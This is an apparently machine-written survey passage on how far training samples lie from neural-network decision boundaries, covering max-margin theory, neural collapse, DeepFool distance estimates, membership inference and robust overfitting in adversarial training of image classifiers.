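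The gap between the smallest input distance and its maximum closes very slowly, like 1/log t, while the loss falls like 1/t. Increasing t from 1,000 to 1,000,000 doubles log t, so it roughly halves the gap.

Soudry and colleagues saw a similar pattern in a convolutional network on CIFAR-10. Between epochs 400 and 4,000, the training loss fell from 0.002 to 0.00003, while the norm of the last layer's weights rose only from 20.3 to 27.5. Validation error improved slightly, from 9.1% to 8.9%, but validation loss rose from 0.77 to 1.18. Larger weights also make the network more confident in its remaining mistakes, so validation loss can rise without the decision boundary getting worse.

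The theorem does not extend to every optimiser. Adam, which adapts the step size for each weight, fitted a simple two-dimensional dataset perfectly, but its weights did not approach the maximum-margin direction. For multilayer networks, the theorem covers only training a single layer after the ReLU units have stopped switching on and off.

### Normalised margins in deep networks

Lyu and Li (2019), in *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks*, removed the restriction to one layer. Their theorems cover homogeneous networks, in which multiplying all the weights θ by c multiplies the output by c^L. ReLU networks without bias terms have this property, with L equal to the number of layers. Since such scaling leaves the decision boundary where it is, Lyu and Li divide it out and study the normalised margin,

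smallest output margin in the training set / ‖θ‖^L.

"Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks" assumes that the training loss at some point becomes low enough to guarantee that every sample is classified correctly, and cites Allen-Zhu and colleagues as a reason to expect this of wide networks. From then on, gradient flow never lowers a smoothed version of the normalised margin. For the exponential loss, this smoothed margin is log(1/loss)/‖θ‖^L, and the difference between it and the exact normalised margin tends to zero.

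The theorems also imply that the smallest output margin grows like log t, as in the example with two points. The cross-entropy theorem of Allen-Zhu and colleagues leaves this growth unproven. The length of the weight vector tends to infinity as well, so the weights eventually leave the neighbourhood of their initial values in which the earlier proof works. (For ReLU networks, Lyu and Li's proof needs infinitely small steps. With steps of ordinary size, it needs smooth activations.)

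The direction of the weights approaches solutions of the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions for the problem

minimise ½‖θ‖² subject to every training sample having an output margin of at least 1.

Every optimum of this margin-maximisation problem satisfies the KKT conditions. For linear classifiers, any solution that satisfies the conditions is also an optimum, but a deep network can satisfy them without having the largest possible normalised margin.

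Lyu and Li also trained a convolutional network on MNIST for 10,000 epochs, with a learning rate that rose as the loss fell. Between epoch 38 and the end, the training loss fell from 10⁻¹⁰ to 10⁻⁸⁸². For a single sample, those losses correspond to output margins of about 23 and 2,030. The normalised margin rose 21-fold. Input distances also grew noticeably. From epoch 935 onwards, however, the normalised margin rose 2.6-fold while the share of samples with input distances above some radii barely changed. Lyu and Li suggest that the local Lipschitz constant may have changed along with the margin.

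### Neural collapse and equal margins

The margin theorems concern the samples nearest the boundary. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, looked at all the training samples in feature space. They trained 480 networks of three architectures on seven image datasets, well past the point where the training error reaches zero, and found four tendencies that they call neural collapse:

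- The features of each class's training samples gather at their class mean.
- The class means, measured from the overall mean, approach equal lengths and the widest possible equal angles. With C classes, the cosine of each angle is −1/(C − 1), so ten classes are about 96° apart.
- The last layer's weight vectors line up with the class means.
- The network's prediction becomes the class whose mean is nearest.

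If the collapse were complete, the boundary between two classes would lie halfway between their means. With r for the length of each centred class mean, every training sample would then have the same feature distance,

r · √( C / (2(C − 1)) ),

which is 0.745r for ten classes. It would also be equally far from the boundary with each of the nine rival classes. No training sample would lie near the boundary in feature space, which is about as strong a case as one could make for the claim that fitted samples are far away.

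Real networks approach this state slowly, if at all. In *Distribution of Classification Margins*, Banburski, De La Torre and colleagues (2021) start from a theoretical prediction that all training samples will end up with the same output margin. This is possible when there are many more dimensions than samples, because a hyperplane can then be equally far from all of them. But when they trained a five-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10, the margins were still far from equal after 200 epochs. They became more equal over time only when the network was trained with both batch normalisation, which rescales activations within each batch, and weight decay, a penalty on large weights. Papyan and colleagues used both techniques, so neural collapse may depend on them.

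Banburski and colleagues then tested how many samples the network still needs once it has fitted them all. They discarded the samples with the largest margins and continued training on only 200 of the original 50,000. Test accuracy fell by 2.89% with one common set of settings and by as little as 0.18% with small batches and a high learning rate, but it fell by more than 30% with some other settings. The other 49,800 images had already shaped the network's features, so the experiment does not show that 200 images are enough to train a network from scratch.

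The samples with the smallest margins also vary between training runs. Two networks trained to distinguish cars from birds, with initial weights drawn from the same distribution, shared 63% of their 200 smallest-margin samples. Banburski and colleagues emphasise the mismatch and attribute it to the random initial weights. However, two random sets of 200 from the 10,000 training images would share only about 2%, so a sample's margin evidently depends heavily on the image too.

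### Collapsed features under attack

Papyan and colleagues report that networks become more robust to adversarial perturbations as their features collapse. Su, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Robustness of Neural Collapse and the Neural Collapse of Robustness*, measured how much protection the collapsed features provide. They trained two convolutional architectures on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 for 400 epochs and attacked the training images with PGD, mainly at a radius of 8/255.

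When Su and colleagues ran targeted attacks on ordinarily trained networks, the features of the altered image landed almost exactly at the target class's mean. A change of at most 8/255 per pixel value can therefore move a sample's features the full distance between two class means, which is twice the distance to the boundary. These networks separate the training samples widely in feature space, even though the same samples lie close to the decision boundary in input space.

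The damage seems to build up in the later layers. Su and colleagues also classified the altered images by the nearest class mean in each layer. This simple rule still got many of them right in the early layers but stopped working deeper in the network.

Adversarial training largely prevents these jumps on the training set. In networks trained on PGD perturbations, the features of both the original and the perturbed images collapse to class means with the same symmetrical arrangement, although samples vary more within each class. The perturbed images stay in their own class, which suggests that the original images lie farther than the training radius from the decision boundary, though PGD may miss closer adversarial examples.

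Networks trained with TRADES fitted the training data just as well but showed much less collapse, so collapse does not seem to be necessary for a robust fit. It is not sufficient either, because the ordinarily trained networks showed collapse without a robust fit.

Training samples can collapse without new samples collapsing. *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) reports that a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 did not collapse on test images. It also describes several settings in which more collapse in training was associated with worse test performance.

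### Large margins with small input distances

Samples can stay close to the decision boundary even with unlimited training, despite the slow growth of the normalised margin. In *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks*, Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022) prove this for some datasets that other networks fit with much larger input distances.

Their introductory example has d samples in d dimensions. Sample xⱼ has the value √d in coordinate j and zero everywhere else, and half the samples have the label yⱼ = +1 and half −1. Two networks with one hidden layer fit these data:

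N(x) = Σⱼ yⱼ · ReLU( 2⟨xⱼ, x⟩/d − 1 )

N′(x) = Σⱼ yⱼ · ReLU( ⟨xⱼ, x⟩/d )

N and N′ both give every training sample an output margin of exactly 1. In N, the bias of −1 keeps every neuron except the sample's own well below its activation threshold, so a small perturbation affects only one neuron. The output reaches zero only after a change of √d/2. In N′, all the other neurons are exactly at their activation threshold. Slightly raising every coordinate that belongs to the opposite class switches on d/2 neurons, and their outputs add up. A total change of √2 can therefore reach the decision boundary, however large d is.

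For d = 10,000, where each sample has a length of 100, the two networks compare as follows.

| | N (with biases) | N′ (without biases) |
|---|---|---|
| Output margin of every training sample | 1 | 1 |
| Sum of squared parameters | 20,004 | 10,001 |
| Normalised margin | 0.00005 | 0.0001 |
| Input distance of every training sample | 50 | about 1.4 |

N′ has twice the normalised margin, but its samples are about 35 times closer to the boundary. Biases add to the length of the parameter vector, so maximising the normalised margin favours removing them, although here the biases keep the samples far from the boundary.

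The general theorem covers ReLU networks with one hidden layer of any width, trained by gradient flow on the logistic or exponential loss. It assumes that the inputs have length √d and are nearly orthogonal, that both classes contain a fixed share of the samples, and that there are not too many samples. Vardi and colleagues show that under these assumptions every solution of the KKT conditions is vulnerable. If the number of samples m is proportional to d and the inner products between samples stay bounded, a perturbation whose size does not grow with d changes the predicted class of every training sample. Changing the predictions of a different network, of width m, would require perturbations proportional to √d.

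Subtracting the same vector z, proportional to Σᵢ yᵢxᵢ, from any positive sample or adding it to any negative one changes the predicted class. Every training sample also has exactly the same output margin in these solutions. All the samples can therefore have equal margins, as they would under neural collapse, and still be close to the boundary.

Nearly orthogonal inputs are a poor model of photographs, because photographs of the same class cluster together. Vardi and colleagues extend the result to larger and clustered datasets, but only for the samples with the smallest margin, which must still meet the original conditions. In their experiments with random inputs, the result held well beyond the proven range. With up to d^1.5 samples, at least 92% had margins within 10% of the smallest, and one small perturbation changed the predicted class of all of these.

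### Why the two results are compatible

The theorem of Vardi and colleagues builds on that of Lyu and Li and is consistent with it. Gradient flow approaches a solution of the KKT conditions, and under the extra assumptions about the data, every such solution has small input distances.

The apparent conflict comes from linear classifiers, where the length of the weight vector is also the slope of the output, so dividing the margin by that length gives the exact input distance. With a hidden layer, the length of the parameter vector limits the slope but does not determine it. For fully connected ReLU networks, the normalised margin is therefore only a lower bound on input distance, and it can be very loose. In the example with d = 10,000, the bounds are 0.00005 and 0.0001, while the true distances are 50 and about 1.4, so the network with the smaller bound has the larger true distance.

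The two papers also measure robustness against different baselines. Lyu and Li found that a network's input distances on MNIST were larger than they had been earlier in training. Vardi and colleagues compare the trained network with the most robust one they can construct for the same data. Longer training can therefore make a network more robust while still leaving it far less robust than the constructed one.

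Adding parameters is only a partial remedy. In *The Price of Robustness*, von Berg, Fono and colleagues (2026) make assumptions about how the inputs are spread and how noisy the labels are. They then prove that a classifier with about as many parameters as training samples cannot both fit the data and keep the average input distance over the data distribution large. Doing both takes on the order of n · d parameters for n samples in d dimensions. For CIFAR-10 that would be about 154 million, or fewer if the images vary in far fewer than 3,072 dimensions. The robust network that Vardi and colleagues construct has a parameter count of the same order, with one neuron per sample and d weights per neuron.

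This condition is necessary for large input distances, but meeting it does not guarantee that training produces them. In experiments by von Berg and colleagues on MNIST and CIFAR-10, wider networks had larger average input distances. On the random data of Vardi and colleagues, however, increasing the width from 100 to 8,000 neurons hardly changed the size of the perturbation needed to change the network's classification. Extra width makes robust solutions available, but whether gradient descent finds them appears to depend on the data.

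## How far training images lie from the decision boundary

The theorem of Vardi and colleagues does not cover ordinary image classifiers, so researchers have to measure input distance in these networks. Computing it exactly is intractable for a deep network, and the estimates researchers use instead depend on the method.

### How DeepFool estimates the distance

Many of these estimates come from an algorithm that Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, built up from the linear case. There, as with feature distance, each rival class k has its own flat boundary with the predicted class p, at a distance of

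dₖ = ( z(p) − z(k) ) / ‖wₚ − wₖ‖,

where z is a class's logit and w its weight vector. The nearest boundary need not belong to the class with the second-highest logit. If that class is 2 logits behind and the weight difference has length 4, its boundary is 0.5 away. A third class that is 3 logits behind, with a weight difference of length 10, has a boundary only 0.3 away.

For a neural network, DeepFool repeats the linear calculation:

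1. Replace each class score with its linear approximation at the current point.
2. Compute dₖ for every rival class, with gradients in place of weight vectors, and pick the smallest.
3. Move by the shortest path to that linear boundary.
4. If the network still predicts the original class, start again from the new point.

The estimate is the length of the total displacement. DeepFool lengthens the displacement by 2% to make sure that it crosses the boundary. The true input distance cannot be larger than this estimate, because the path to a point with a different label crosses the boundary.

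The true distance can be smaller than DeepFool's estimate, because DeepFool follows only the local slope. Suppose the margin falls gently to zero over 3 units in one direction, while in another it rises slightly before dropping to zero after 1 unit. DeepFool takes the first direction and returns 3. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues acknowledge that their algorithm is greedy and may miss the smallest perturbation, although they believe it usually comes close.

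A cruder method can greatly overestimate the distance to the boundary. On one CIFAR-10 network, DeepFool needed an average perturbation of 2.3% of the image's length. An older and much slower optimisation method needed 2.4%, and a method that takes a single gradient step needed 12%. On GoogLeNet, an ImageNet classifier, DeepFool needed 0.19% and the single-step method 4.7%. The single-step estimate for GoogLeNet was therefore about 25 times too large, or more if DeepFool also overestimates the distance.

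### Distances during training

Mickisch and colleagues used DeepFool to track how far inputs lay from the decision boundary during training, in both the ℓ2 and the ℓ∞ norm. Their main results come from a convolutional network trained on Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of small greyscale pictures of clothing. In each of the first 40 epochs (passes through the training set), they averaged the distances of 1,000 random training images and 1,000 random test images. In an appendix, they add results on MNIST for a dense network, in which every neuron receives input from the whole previous layer. They also claim results for CIFAR-10 in the abstract, but in the appendix they defer those to a future version, so the evidence they present covers only two fairly easy datasets.

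Before training, the images were very close to the decision boundary. The average distance jumped after the first epoch, then fell and never returned to that peak. Most of the fall came early, but distances kept shrinking even after accuracy had almost stopped changing. Distances did not differ significantly between training and test images.

The Fashion-MNIST network had not reached competitive error rates after 40 epochs, although Mickisch and colleagues report that the same trends continued with longer training. The MNIST network is a better test of the claim about convergence, because its training and test errors quickly fell almost to zero. For this network, the average distance to the boundary also declined slightly but visibly after the first epoch.

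These averages include misclassified images, which were much closer to the boundary than correctly classified ones. Training moves the boundary towards a misclassified image and eventually past it. The image is then correctly classified, but at first it is only just on the right side, so it lowers the average distance for correctly classified images. Mickisch and colleagues think this explains only part of the decline, since the whole distribution of distances for correctly classified images also shifted towards zero.

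A repeat of the experiment used adversarial training, replacing half of each batch with images perturbed by PGD. On Fashion-MNIST, the average distance from the decision boundary stayed fairly high, declining only slightly in later epochs. On MNIST, it rose during training and was nearly twice as large as with ordinary training. The ℓ2 distances increased as well, even though the PGD perturbations were limited in the ℓ∞ norm.

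Mickisch and colleagues could not explain why distances shrank under ordinary training, but they had evidence against two explanations. One is that the networks lack the capacity to be both accurate and robust. Adversarial training produced much larger distances with the same architectures, and on MNIST it did so with near-optimal error rates. The other is overfitting, which should raise the test error, but distances shrank even while the test error was falling.

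### The smallest distance and the average distance

A shrinking average distance does not contradict the maximum-margin theorem of Soudry and colleagues, because the theorem is about the smallest input distance in the training set. Wu and Yu (2019), in *Understanding Adversarial Robustness*, found that the smallest distance can grow while the average falls.

Increasing the smallest distance between the samples and the decision boundary can reduce the average distance. Suppose nine positive samples are at (10, 0), one is at (1, 3), and the negative samples are their mirror images through the origin. The vertical axis separates the two classes. It is 10 from nine of the positive samples and 1 from the tenth, an average of 9.1. The maximum-margin boundary is perpendicular to the direction (1, 3) and is √10, or about 3.16, from every sample. This more than triples the smallest distance but cuts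 the average by almost two thirds, because moving the boundary away from one sample in each class brings it closer to all the others.

Wu and Yu observed this with logistic regression, a linear classifier, trained to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones. The theorem applies here, and the distances can be calculated exactly. The smallest distance rose towards its theoretical maximum, while the average fell sharply in the first few epochs and kept falling after the training error had reached zero. Because the average fell on both training and test images and the test error never rose, Wu and Yu also reject overfitting as the cause.

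They found the same pattern on CIFAR-10 with logistic regression, a dense network and a convolutional network. For the two neural networks, they estimated the distance to the decision boundary in input space by dividing the output margin by a local Lipschitz constant, as in Hein and Andriushchenko's bound. They took this constant to be the largest gradient among random points near the image. The result only approximates a lower bound, because random points can miss the steepest slope, while DeepFool gives an upper bound. Both estimates decline, so the decline is unlikely to be an artefact of DeepFool.

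Wu and Yu increased the average input distance by adding a reward for large feature distances to the loss, along with a penalty on layers that stretch distances. The average for the dense CIFAR-10 network rose from 0.17 to 0.54, while its accuracy fell from 54.0% to 50.4%. For a convolutional network on MNIST, the average rose from 1.01 to 1.40 with no loss of accuracy.

The difference between smallest and average distance does not fully explain Lyu and Li's result, because the share of their MNIST images with input distances above certain radii grew. They trained for much longer, so distances may shrink early in training and recover much later. This is only a guess, because the experiments also used different networks.

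### Near in a few directions, far in most

Input distance measures how far an image is from the decision boundary only in the direction where the boundary is closest. For a linear classifier in D dimensions, the boundary is on the order of √D times farther away in a random direction. For CIFAR-10 images, √D is about 55.

Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas and colleagues (2020), in *Hold me tight! Influence of discriminative features on deep network boundaries*, investigated which directions are the short ones. They restricted DeepFool to chosen sets of directions and applied it to networks trained to about 100% training accuracy. Their first dataset had 100 dimensions, of which only one direction carried information about the class and the rest contained noise. A dense network with ten hidden layers gave these median distances:

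| Permitted directions | Median distance to the boundary |
|---|---|
| The informative direction | 2.5 |
| All directions perpendicular to it | 12.4 |
| A random three-dimensional subspace | 27.9 |
| A three-dimensional subspace perpendicular to the informative direction | 102.0 |

Nobody knows in advance which directions of change are informative in real images, so the directions were sorted by spatial frequency. Low frequencies are broad, smooth changes across the image, while high frequencies are fine patterns. On MNIST and ImageNet, the decision boundary was close for low-frequency changes and much farther away for high-frequency ones. On CIFAR-10, the distances were more even across frequencies.

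To test whether the network architecture caused this pattern, Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues swapped the low and high frequencies in the images and trained new networks on them. On MNIST and ImageNet, the short and long distances to the boundary largely swapped too. They also trained a network on CIFAR-10 images with the high frequencies removed. It was almost insensitive to high-frequency changes, and its accuracy on ordinary test images was only about three percentage points lower. These results are good evidence that networks form their boundaries across the directions that distinguish the classes in the training data.

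A fitted image is far from the decision boundary in most directions, but it can be very close to it in the few directions that separate its class from another.

The boundary's distance from one image can also change without much effect on its distance from others. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues took a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, replaced 100 of its training images with adversarially perturbed versions, and trained it a little longer. The boundary moved much farther from those 100 images in the original adversarial direction. The change was far smaller for 1,000 unmodified images, and test accuracy stayed at 90%.

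### Excess distance under adversarial training

Full adversarial training also changes the distance to the decision boundary in directions where its perturbations are very small. On CIFAR-10, Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues found that the distance increased most at high frequencies, even though the perturbations generated during training had hardly any high-frequency content. The robust network no longer used some of the fine patterns that help an ordinary network tell the classes apart.

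This may partly explain why robust networks are less accurate on unperturbed images. *Towards the Desirable Decision Boundary by Moderate-Margin Adversarial Training* (2022) attributes some of the loss to excessive margins, where adversarial training moves the boundary farther in adversarial directions than robustness at the chosen radius requires. The problem arises mainly with images near the boundary. If training pushes the boundary too far from one of these images, the boundary can end up among natural images of another class, and this happens more often with a larger training radius. The paper proposes pushing the boundary only slightly during adversarial training.

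Rade and Moosavi-Dezfooli proposed a method for reducing excessive margins in *Reducing excessive margin to achieve a better accuracy vs. robustness trade-off* (2022). *Robust Alignment* (2026), which also tries to reconcile accuracy with robustness, cites their paper. If excessive margins do reduce accuracy, the best distance between a training image and the decision boundary depends on where the neighbouring classes are, and a single radius for every image will be too large for some of them.

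### Training images compared with unseen images

Other evidence, from membership inference, suggests that training images do lie farther from the decision boundary than images the network has never seen. Membership inference is the attempt to determine from a network's behaviour whether a particular sample was in its training set. Researchers usually study it as a privacy risk, but an attack based on distance to the boundary in input space also tests whether fitted samples lie farther away.

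Choquette-Choo, Tramèr and colleagues (2020), in *Label-Only Membership Inference Attacks*, ran such a test using only the labels that a network returns. They estimated each image's ℓ2 distance to the boundary, set the distance of misclassified images to zero, and classified an image as a training image if its distance exceeded a threshold. Half of the images in the test came from the training set. Under these conditions,

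accuracy = ½ + ½ · (share of training images beyond the threshold − share of unseen images beyond it).

The networks were heavily overfitted, so a simple baseline that labels every correctly classified image a training image already does well. The accuracies of the baseline and of the distance test therefore give two differences between training and unseen images:

| | CIFAR-100, 30,000 training images | MNIST, 1,000 training images |
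|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the baseline | 83.5% | 53.2% |
| Accuracy of the distance test | 88.0% | 57.8% |
| Difference in share classified correctly | 67 points | 6.4 points |
| Difference in share beyond the distance threshold | 76 points | 15.6 points |

On both datasets, using distance adds about nine percentage points to the difference found from classification accuracy alone. But at 57.8%, the MNIST test is not much better than random guessing, so the distances of training and unseen images must overlap heavily.

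Li and Zhang (2020), in *Membership Leakage in Label-Only Exposures*, also concluded independently that training samples lie farther from the boundary than other samples. However, the distance estimates in such experiments are rough. *Membership inference attack with relative decision boundary distance* (2023) reports that the usual label-only search, which starts from a random image, missed the nearest boundary for more than half of the samples. Starting instead by checking the boundary with every other class solved this for almost all of them. Random errors of this kind would tend to make a difference between the two groups harder to detect, and seem less likely to create one.

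Even a small difference between training samples and new ones can help a dataset's owner establish whether someone else's network was trained on it, if the owner can combine many samples. *Dataset Inference* (Maini, Yaghini and Papernot, 2021) uses this idea. It first analyses a linear classifier whose inputs have some coordinates that determine the label and D coordinates of pure noise with variance σ². After one pass of gradient descent, the average output margin is Dσ² larger on the training samples than on new samples. The weights include each training sample's own noise, so when the classifier is given that sample again, the noise aligns with the weights and increases the margin.

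The difference Dσ² does not depend on the number of training samples, but the margins vary more as that number grows. With 50,000 training samples and 900 noise coordinates, deciding whether a single sample was used in training is therefore barely better than guessing, while deciding this for the whole dataset almost always gives the right answer.

For deep networks, Maini and colleagues measured the distances from each sample to several other classes and trained a model to combine them into one score. They then tested whether the owner's training samples scored differently from unseen samples. On CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, ImageNet and SVHN (photographs of house numbers), 50 training samples were enough to identify a stolen model or dataset with over 99% confidence.

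Maini and colleagues motivate the method with the idea that training tends to maximise the distance between training examples and a classifier's decision boundaries. Taken literally, this conflicts with the shrinking average distances reported by Mickisch and colleagues and by Wu and Yu. The method doesn't depend on this idea, since it requires only some consistent difference between training and unseen samples.

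### Why the measurements seem to disagree

These findings conflict only partly, because they come from different comparisons. The falling average comes from comparing the same network at different times, while membership inference compares two groups of images at one time. Distances can shrink for both groups but shrink less for the training images. This does not explain why Mickisch and colleagues found no significant difference between training and test images.

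Their sample size is probably not the reason. With 1,000 images in each group, they could have detected a difference of about a tenth of a standard deviation. If distances in both groups followed bell curves of equal width, the 57.8% that Choquette-Choo and colleagues measured on MNIST would correspond to a difference of about 0.4 standard deviations, which Mickisch and colleagues would almost certainly have detected.

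The degree of overfitting is a better explanation, and Choquette-Choo and colleagues tested it. When they increased the number of CIFAR-10 training images from 100 to 10,000, the gap between training and test accuracy narrowed and all their attacks became steadily less accurate. Adding shifted copies to a training set of 2,500 images raised test accuracy from 49.7% to 58.7% and also weakened the distance test. When they retrained only the last layer of a network already trained on CIFAR-100, the distance test did no better than the baseline. They trained their MNIST network on only 1,000 images, while Mickisch and colleagues appear to have used all 60,000 training images in each of MNIST and Fashion-MNIST.

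The papers also measure distance differently. Choquette-Choo and colleagues give a misclassified image a distance of zero, whereas Mickisch and colleagues give it its positive distance to the boundary. Test sets usually contain more misclassified images than training sets, so the first convention widens the difference between training and test images and the second narrows it. The score of Maini and colleagues also uses distances to several classes, so it can differ between training and unseen images even when their average distance to the nearest boundary is about the same. Unlike overfitting, neither explanation has been tested directly, which would mean applying both measures to the same network.

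Adversarial training may make training images easier to tell apart from new ones. Choquette-Choo and colleagues cite Song, Shokri and Mittal (2019) on how networks trained to resist adversarial examples can become more vulnerable to membership inference. That work used confidence scores, so it is only indirect evidence about distance. It still suggests that robust training can affect training images differently from new ones, even when it increases the average distance of both from the decision boundary.

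## The 2020 experiments that established robust overfitting

To establish robust overfitting, Rice and colleagues ran adversarial training until it converged and tracked the error under attack along the way.

### Set-up and main results

Most of the networks were ResNet-18s. The main CIFAR-10 result used a Wide ResNet with 28 layers and ten times the usual number of channels in each, and the ImageNet experiments used a ResNet-50. Training on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 ran for 200 epochs. The learning rate started at 0.1 and fell by a factor of 10 at epoch 100 and again at epoch 150. For SVHN it started at 0.01.

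Rice and colleagues used PGD attacks in both training and testing, with ten steps of size 2/255 inside an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255. On ImageNet they used a radius of 4/255 and continued training robust networks that another group had released.

Each run has a "best" and a "final" robust test error. The best error is the lowest of any checkpoint, a copy of the network saved during training. The final error is the average over the last five epochs. The table gives both for the ℓ∞ runs, in per cent, along with the ordinary test error of the same networks. The last column is the robust error minus the ordinary error, which is the boundary error from the TRADES paper.

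| Dataset | Robust test error, best → final | Ordinary test error | Correct but within the radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 39.0 → 45.6 | 10.2 → 10.0 | 28.8 → 35.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | 43.2 → 51.4 | 13.9 → 13.4 | 29.3 → 38.0 |
| CIFAR-100 | 71.9 → 78.6 | 47.3 → 45.9 | 24.6 → 32.7 |
| ImageNet | 62.7 → 85.5 | 37.0 → 50.5 | 25.7 → 35.0 |

Comparing a minimum with an average exaggerates the rise in robust test error, because the lowest of many noisy measurements is low partly by chance. The effect is small on CIFAR-10. Rice and colleagues held out 1,000 training images and used them to choose a checkpoint of a ResNet-18. Its robust test error was 46.9%, compared with 46.7% for the checkpoint that did best on the test set.

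The ImageNet figures are much less certain. Over the last five epochs, the robust error had a standard deviation of almost nine percentage points, and the ordinary error varied even more. It is clear enough that robust error rose, since the released network started at 66.4% and briefly improved to 62.7% before it deteriorated, but the exact size of the increase is uncertain.

The error also rose under ℓ2 perturbations, though usually by less. At a radius of 128/255, it went from 28.4% to 31.1% on CIFAR-10 and from 25.2% to 26.4% on SVHN. The same problem occurred on CIFAR-10 with TRADES and with adversarial training using the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which takes a single gradient step instead of ten.

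### What happens to input distances

Rice and colleagues plot robust training error but do not tabulate it. They report that the final network had a lower robust training error than the checkpoint with the best test result at every network width they tried.

As training continues, more training images lie farther than the radius from the decision boundary, but fewer test images do. On CIFAR-10, the ordinary test error was slightly lower at the end of training than at the best checkpoint, yet PGD found about 870 more test images, out of 10,000, that were correctly classified but within 8/255 of the boundary.

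This result makes it harder to infer from convergence that samples are far from the decision boundary. Adversarial training optimises input distance much more directly than ordinary training, so there is more reason to expect its fitted samples to be far from the boundary. But as the last part of training pushes the remaining training images past the radius, the distance for new images falls.

In catastrophic overfitting, a network trained against a weak single-step attack stops resisting stronger attacks, even on its training images. Robust overfitting, by contrast, appears only on new images and under the same attack used in training. Lin (2025) argues in *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* that in both of these, and in ordinary overfitting, the network memorises particular training patterns too strongly.

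### Learning rates and network width

On CIFAR-10, robust test error falls right after the first drop in the learning rate and then starts to rise. To test whether this tenfold drop was too abrupt, Rice and colleagues tried four gentler schedules, including a linear decline, a cosine curve and a reduction in small steps over 500 epochs. The error curves became smoother, but robust overfitting still occurred, and each gentler schedule's best checkpoint was worse than that of the abrupt schedule.

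Tuning the abrupt schedule helped only a little. Dropping the learning rate to 0.006 instead of 0.01 lowered the best error of a ResNet-18 from 46.7% to 46.0%, but the error then rose as before.

Robust overfitting can start without a drop in the learning rate. On SVHN, where training started at a lower learning rate, the error began to rise before the first drop. The released ImageNet network for the ℓ∞ norm also deteriorated while training at a constant learning rate of 0.001. It seems that the learning rate only has to be low enough, and on CIFAR-10 the scheduled drop lowers it to that level.

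Rice and colleagues next tested network size as a possible cause, since large networks have more room to memorise. As they varied the width of their Wide ResNet, robust test error followed the double descent often seen in ordinary training, where test error falls as the network grows, rises, and then falls again once the network is large enough to fit all the data easily. Doubling the width from the standard setting lowered the best robust test error from 43.2% to 41.8% and the final error from 51.4% to 48.8%.

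Wider networks are therefore more robust at both points in training, but their error still rises by 7.0 percentage points from the first to the second, compared with 8.2 at the standard width. Longer training and greater width can both be seen as making a model more complex, so it's a little surprising that they have opposite effects on robustness. Overparameterisation doesn't appear to cause robust overfitting, but increasing it doesn't eliminate the problem.

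### Penalties, augmentation and early stopping

The next experiments tested the usual remedies for overfitting, all on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18. The ℓ1 and ℓ2 penalties add the size of the weights to the loss. Cutout masks a random square of each training image. Mixup trains on weighted averages of two images and their labels. In the semi-supervised runs, an ordinary classifier labelled 500,000 additional images, and half of each training batch came from these images. The table gives robust test error in per cent, with each method at its best setting.

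| Method | Best | Final |
|---|---|---|
| Early stopping with held-out images | 46.7 | 46.9 |
| ℓ1 penalty | 48.6 | 53.0 |
| ℓ2 penalty | 46.4 | 51.4 or 55.2 |
| Cutout | 46.7 | 48.8 |
| Mixup | 46.3 | 49.1 |
| Semi-supervised data | 40.2 | 47.1 |

(The paper gives two different final errors for the ℓ2 penalty.) By the end of training, none of the methods had beaten early stopping. Weak penalties left robust overfitting in place, while strong ones removed the gap between training and test error only by making both errors high. Cutout behaved similarly. Mixup slowed the overfitting but raised the ordinary test error to 23.3%, compared with 18.2% for early stopping.

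Semi-supervised training with additional data, combined with early stopping, was the only method that improved significantly on early stopping alone. It reduced robust error to 40.2%. Robust error did not rise steadily in the semi-supervised runs. The large difference between the best and final error came mostly from fluctuations of almost ten percentage points between epochs, and early stopping avoids the epochs with high error.

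Early stopping also changed the ranking of training methods. TRADES had looked like a substantial advance over PGD training because of its reported robust error of 43.4% on CIFAR-10. Rice and colleagues trained a network of comparable size with plain PGD, stopped early and got 43.2%.

Those two figures come from slightly different versions of the attack. With the attack from the TRADES paper, the figures are 42.3% for PGD training and 43.4% for TRADES. With the somewhat stronger attack of Rice and colleagues, they are 43.2% and 45.0%. Plain PGD training does slightly better both times, although its checkpoint was chosen on the test set.

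The released TRADES code ran for 76 epochs, one epoch past its first drop in the learning rate. In the reproduction by Rice and colleagues, robust test error was lowest at exactly this point. When they trained TRADES until it converged, its robust test error rose to 50.6%. Much of the apparent progress over PGD training had therefore come from early stopping.

### Why the decline follows a drop in the learning rate

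Ordinary training also lowers the learning rate, usually without harm. Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Balance, Imbalance, and Rebalance*, therefore look for the explanation in the inner maximisation, which ordinary training lacks. They treat the inner maximisation and the outer minimisation as two players in a game. At a high learning rate the two are balanced, and robust accuracy stays roughly constant. Lowering the rate lets the network fit finer local detail, which upsets the balance.

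The detail that matters consists of non-robust features. These are patterns that go together with a class in the data but that a small perturbation can reverse. With two classes labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature f is useful if the average of y · f(x) is positive. It is non-robust if the average of

min over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of y · f(x + δ)

is negative, so that the worst perturbation within the radius makes it point to the wrong class.

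Suppose that PGD perturbs a training image of a cat until the network classifies it as a dog. The image now contains some of the fine texture typical of dogs. The network can fit many such images only after the learning rate drops. It then learns to classify this one as a cat, and in doing so partly learns to associate dog texture with the label "cat".

That moves the decision boundary farther from the training cat and closer to a new picture of a dog, which does no harm to the training image but makes the new picture easier to attack. Previously, an attack had to add patterns from another class. Now it can strengthen the dog's own texture, which is easy to find from the original image, and the network classifies the picture as a cat.

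Wang and colleagues tested this account in several ways, first by varying when the learning rate dropped. Robust overfitting began immediately whenever they introduced a drop, and did not occur before the end of training if there was none. A larger drop also led to more overfitting.

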